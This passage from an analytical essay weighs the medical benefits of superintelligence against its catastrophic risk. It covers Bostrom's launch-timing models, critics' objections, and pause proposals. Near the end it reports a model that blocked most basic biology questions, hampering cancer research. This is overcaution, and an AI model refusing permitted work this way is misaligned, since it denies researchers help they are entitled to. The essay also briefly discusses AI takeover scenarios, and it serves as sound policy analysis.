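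The discount proportionally reduces the number of deaths that waiting would cause. If superintelligence would on average prevent a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths, and would need to lower the risk of catastrophe by less than a tenth of a percentage point to be worthwhile. Even Lifland's many years of delay might then be justified. A ten-year pause would lead to about 62 million more deaths, so it would again need to lower the risk by three quarters of a point. Counting lives this way slightly favours haste, because people who die of disease are mostly old, while a catastrophe would also kill the young.

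Bostrom does the calculation in years of life rather than lives. In his first model with delay, safety work lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying at a constant rate. A little calculus gives the best time to launch, which is as soon as:

risk ≤ (1/L0 − 1/L1) ÷ (1/L0 + k)

Here k is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 5% a year (from 20% to 19%, for example), k is about 0.051. The table applies this rule to the earlier cases.

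| Years left if superintelligence succeeds | Break-even risk, now or never | Launch once the risk is below | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% | 32% | none |
| 176 (a 10% chance of 1,400) | 77% | 25% | none |
| 115 | 65% | 21% | none |
| 60 | 33% | 11% | 12 years |
| 54 (a 1% chance of 1,400) | 25% | 8% | 17 years |
| 45 | 11% | 4% | 33 years |

With 60 years at stake and a 20% risk, launching today is better than never launching, but waiting 12 years is better than both. A person who discounts the promise from 1,400 years to 60 should therefore go from wanting no delay to wanting a long one, even if their estimate of the risk stays the same.

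Bostrom notes that very slow and very fast progress on safety both favour an early launch. The longest waits come at rates in between. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that the rule is to launch at any risk below 69%. If the risk halves every year, the rule is to wait until it reaches about 3%, but even from 50% that takes less than four years.

But his model exaggerates the harm of short delays. It gives a person with 40 years left a constant one in 40 chance of dying each year, although most of that person's risk usually comes in old age. That rate implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. With the real death rate, the rule for 1,400 years would be to launch once the risk falls to about 12% instead of 32%, so a starting risk of 20% would mean waiting several years instead of launching immediately.

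Bostrom's later models add a second reason to wait. Once researchers have an AI capable enough to launch, they can test it rather than guess from weaker systems. He expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build such a system quickly and then pause for a few months or a few years before launching it.

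Amodei similarly thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour that worries him. He compares such a pause to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". But these models are also helping to build their successors, so anyone who follows Bostrom's advice to hurry first needs to be confident that they can stop.

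The proposed delays are short. In November Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which companies could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay AI able to do nearly all office work by a median of 3.5 to 5 months. If such an AI would prevent all deaths, the delay would lead to 18 to 26 million deaths, and the rule would have to lower the risk of extinction by two or three tenths of a percentage point to make up for them. If the AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, a reduction of two or three hundredths of a point would be enough. If Anthropic kept up its own trial of a 14-day wait, the median delay would be about four weeks.

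A badly designed pause could also raise the risk. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this might happen. Work could move to less careful countries or to the military, where the public would see less of it. Computer chips could keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance explosively when it ended. A temporary pause could become permanent, and everyone would lose the benefits. Except for the last, these dangers matter just as much to someone who expects few cures.

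### What the model leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects to almost everything about this approach. Häggström is a Swedish mathematician who has written for years about the dangers of AI and counts Bostrom among his main influences. He is most disturbed that Bostrom, whose earlier work argued for caring about people in the far future, now ignores them. Extinction would deprive an enormous number of people of any life, and the model counts that as no loss.

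Even a little concern for future generations changes the result. A commenter on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk, suggested asking what would happen if people were willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for them. In Bostrom's simple model, with 1,400 years at stake and a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, the purely self-interested choice is to launch after about 9 years, at a risk of 32%. If people give up a tenth of the expected gain, they can wait almost 22 years, and the risk falls to 16%.

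Bostrom has told critics that, all things considered, he would not endorse the person-affecting view. He thinks it may deserve some weight among other views and that working out its implications is useful. He also argues that voters and governments care mostly about living people, and often only those in their own country.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers another reply to Häggström's objection. It points out that AI might replace humanity and then spread across the universe. That would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but intelligence that began on Earth would still have a future. The reply works only if the lives of those AIs would have value, and many people who worry about their descendants would find no comfort in it.

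Häggström's second objection is that Bostrom never mentions the need for majority consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes "the most momentous action ever in the history of humanity", just as a surgeon needs the patient's permission whatever the odds. He doubts that people would agree, because most would think you were crazy if you asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000.

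The discount also matters for informed consent. A patient can't give informed consent to an operation if the surgeon has exaggerated its benefits. Likewise, a referendum held after a campaign that promised to end cancer within a decade would be a poor guide to what people would choose if they had heard the true odds.

People also differ in how much they have to lose. Suppose success adds five years to everyone's life. A person of 80 with nine years left would break even at a risk of 36%, and a person of 20 with 60 years left at 8%. Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch, since old, sick and poor people have less to lose. He adds that old people may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but that young people care about their grandparents too, so the two concerns may roughly cancel out.

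The LessWrong commenter who made the calculation about future generations also compared two bargains. In the first, everyone faces a 97% chance of death and a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years. In the second, 97% of people certainly die and the other 3% live another 1,400 years. The simple model scores them equally, but most people would call the second monstrous, even though it guarantees some survivors and the first does not. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people deliberately may differ morally from letting a technology proceed.

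The strongest criticism on the medical side comes from DaystarEld, another commenter, who thinks Bostrom's main results assume a chance close to zero that medicine will learn to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates that chance. He writes that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence, yet he admits that slower ageing would change his answer a great deal. If the rate of age-related decline were going to fall by 90% in five years, people could wait 50 years for safer AI and run less risk than they now run in ten, because five years at today's risk plus 45 at a tenth of it equals 9.5 years at today's risk.

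This criticism is fair, but people who heavily discount translation can't fully rely on it. If biology is too hard and trials are too slow for superintelligence to deliver long lives, ordinary science will probably take even longer. The criticism is most useful to people who hold a middle position, that treatments for ageing are possible and today's tools are good enough to find them. Bostrom agreed in discussion that progress on longevity medicine would be a good reason to take longer over AI.

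### A patient who wants to wait

Emma Pierson is at high risk of cancer and would rather wait, though on Bostrom's account people at high risk of disease should be among the most impatient. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026), she writes that she carries a mutation that gives her a one in four chance of breast cancer by 40. Her mother, who has the same mutation, got the disease at 45. Pierson was 35, and surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier.

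She is also a professor of AI, and Amodei was her mentor when she was a student hoping to use computers to detect cancer. She now finds herself hoping for delays. She even hoped GPT-6 would be a disappointment, but it wasn't.

Part of her reason is that she heavily discounts promises that AI's scientific advances will translate into treatments. Nobody can experiment freely on cancer patients, the way AI can with chess games or computer programs, and she would not bet her life on a cure arriving soon. Most experts in a survey she advised on also expected slower progress than the heads of AI companies do.

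But she says she would cheer if a cure for cancer were the only result of more powerful AI. She wants to slow down because the same systems will change much else, and governments and companies aren't ready. Her example is the release of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic feared that people might use the model to make biological weapons, so it blocked most basic biology questions. For a while, this made its newest model less useful for cancer research than weaker ones. Days after the release, the American government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic shut it down.

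Pierson's essay is evidence that the discount matters to the people for whom the promise is most personal. She might choose differently if she believed that AI would probably cure her within five years. Her choice doesn't refute Bostrom, who acknowledges that people with the same interests may hold different beliefs about the benefits and the danger.

### Doubts that shrink the danger too

Two people can discount the promised cures equally and still disagree about whether to slow down, because they have different reasons. Neither Bostrom nor the critics above separate doubts about capability from doubts about translation. It is easy to do, because the chance of catastrophe splits into two factors just as the chance of cures does:

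P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, given powerful AI)

Estimates of benefit and risk both depend on the chance that powerful AI arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is 90%, and that if powerful AI arrives there is a 20% chance of the cures and a 10% chance of catastrophe. The overall chances are then 18% for the cures and 9% for catastrophe. If a sceptic halves the chance of powerful AI, these fall to 9% and 4.5%, so the cures are still twice as likely as catastrophe. If the sceptic instead halves the chance that the cures follow, both are 9%.

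Doubts about how capable AI will become make the whole subject less urgent but don't favour either side. If the doubt is instead about whether AI's capabilities will translate into real-world benefits, it lowers the expected benefits but leaves most of the danger. As AI keeps improving, the first kind of doubt becomes harder to justify while the second remains reasonable, which strengthens the case for caution.

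Even somebody who doubts that powerful AI will arrive on time should discount the dangers of AI less than the promised cures. AI weaker than the powerful AI Amodei describes can already do harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Attackers don't need a regulator's approval, and they can find out within seconds whether a program that breaks into computers works.

If AI can't predict what happens inside a human body, it will struggle to design either a new drug or a new disease, so doubts about that ability reduce both the expected medical benefit and the expected threat from biological weapons. Doubts about the speed of clinical trials reduce only the expected benefit, because a terrorist doesn't need to run a Phase III trial or establish a safe and effective dose.

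A person may also doubt that intelligence alone achieves much in the physical world. Amodei uses this idea to explain why cures would take years rather than days. This limit should also make a sudden AI takeover less likely, at least if the AI needs factories or laboratories. Sceptics who apply the argument to medicine but not to takeover, or the reverse, are inconsistent.

Amodei disputes any fixed number for the danger. He says the risk depends on what AI's builders do, though people used to imagine them "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice". He thinks the right choices can make it very small. Bostrom's models with safety progress allow for this, but if Amodei is right, that is a reason to take the time to make those choices. If safety work can reduce a 10% risk to 1%, launching before that work is done would mean an expected loss equivalent to more than 700 million lives.

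### Would specialised tools be enough?

Most of these calculations assume that people must choose between superintelligence and medicine as it is today. Javorsky rejects this choice and argues that AI companies take credit for progress that comes from much smaller systems, which scientists build for one purpose and train on carefully chosen data. One example from the interview is software that helps surgeons see whether they have removed a whole tumour. Start-ups and universities make such tools, not the companies racing to build superintelligence.

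Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies' claims, agrees in *F Cancer* with much of Pierson's essay, especially its attack on the idea that technology alone will solve problems like cancer. Pierson also says that scientists have not made full use of the AI they have, including AlphaFold and programs that read scans as well as radiologists do. Amodei, by contrast, expects the largest gains from a general AI that does a biologist's whole job, and Bostrom expects them from superintelligence. Hassabis relies on specialised tools for drug design, although his company is also building general AI.

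If Javorsky is right, we should weigh the danger of superintelligence against only the benefit it would add to that of specialised tools. In Bostrom's formula, this means raising L0. Suppose people would have 40 years with neither technology, 45 with specialised tools and 60 with superintelligence. Counting the tools lowers the break-even risk from 33% (1 − 40/60) to 25% (1 − 45/60). If the tools would give people 55 years, it falls to 8%. So the more a person expects from specialised tools, the less risk they should accept from superintelligence for the sake of cures.

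Her argument that general AI takes money from medicine is weaker. She points out that biotechnology's share of investment is at a 20-year low while record sums go to AI, and she believes the money is moving from one to the other. Some of it surely is, but much of the money for data centres comes from technology companies that would not otherwise have spent it on cancer drugs, and a pause in AI would not send it to the National Cancer Institute. Legislators who want more cancer research can fund it directly.

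Recent results also make the distinction between general and specialised AI less clear. Claude, a general model, designed its protein binders by running specialised programs, and neither Claude nor the programs could have done the whole job alone. On that evidence, Javorsky seems too dismissive of general AI, since a model that can operate many tools saves scientists a great deal of work.

But those results came from existing models, so they show that general AI is useful in medicine, not that medicine needs much stronger AI. The long waits that remain are in human trials, where Javorsky, Teslo and Narasimhan all expect changes in data, rules or organisation to matter a good deal. A country could make most of those changes during a pause.

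The proposals for slowing AI also differ in how much they would affect medicine. Amodei's waiting period would stop companies from using a new model to build its successor, but it would not by itself stop a hospital or drug company from using that model. A ban on training more capable models would leave researchers with today's systems, which they are still learning to use. Strict limits on what models may say about biology would do the most immediate damage to cancer research, as the blocked questions on Fable 5 did. Such limits can hold back that research even while AI companies continue to advance quickly.
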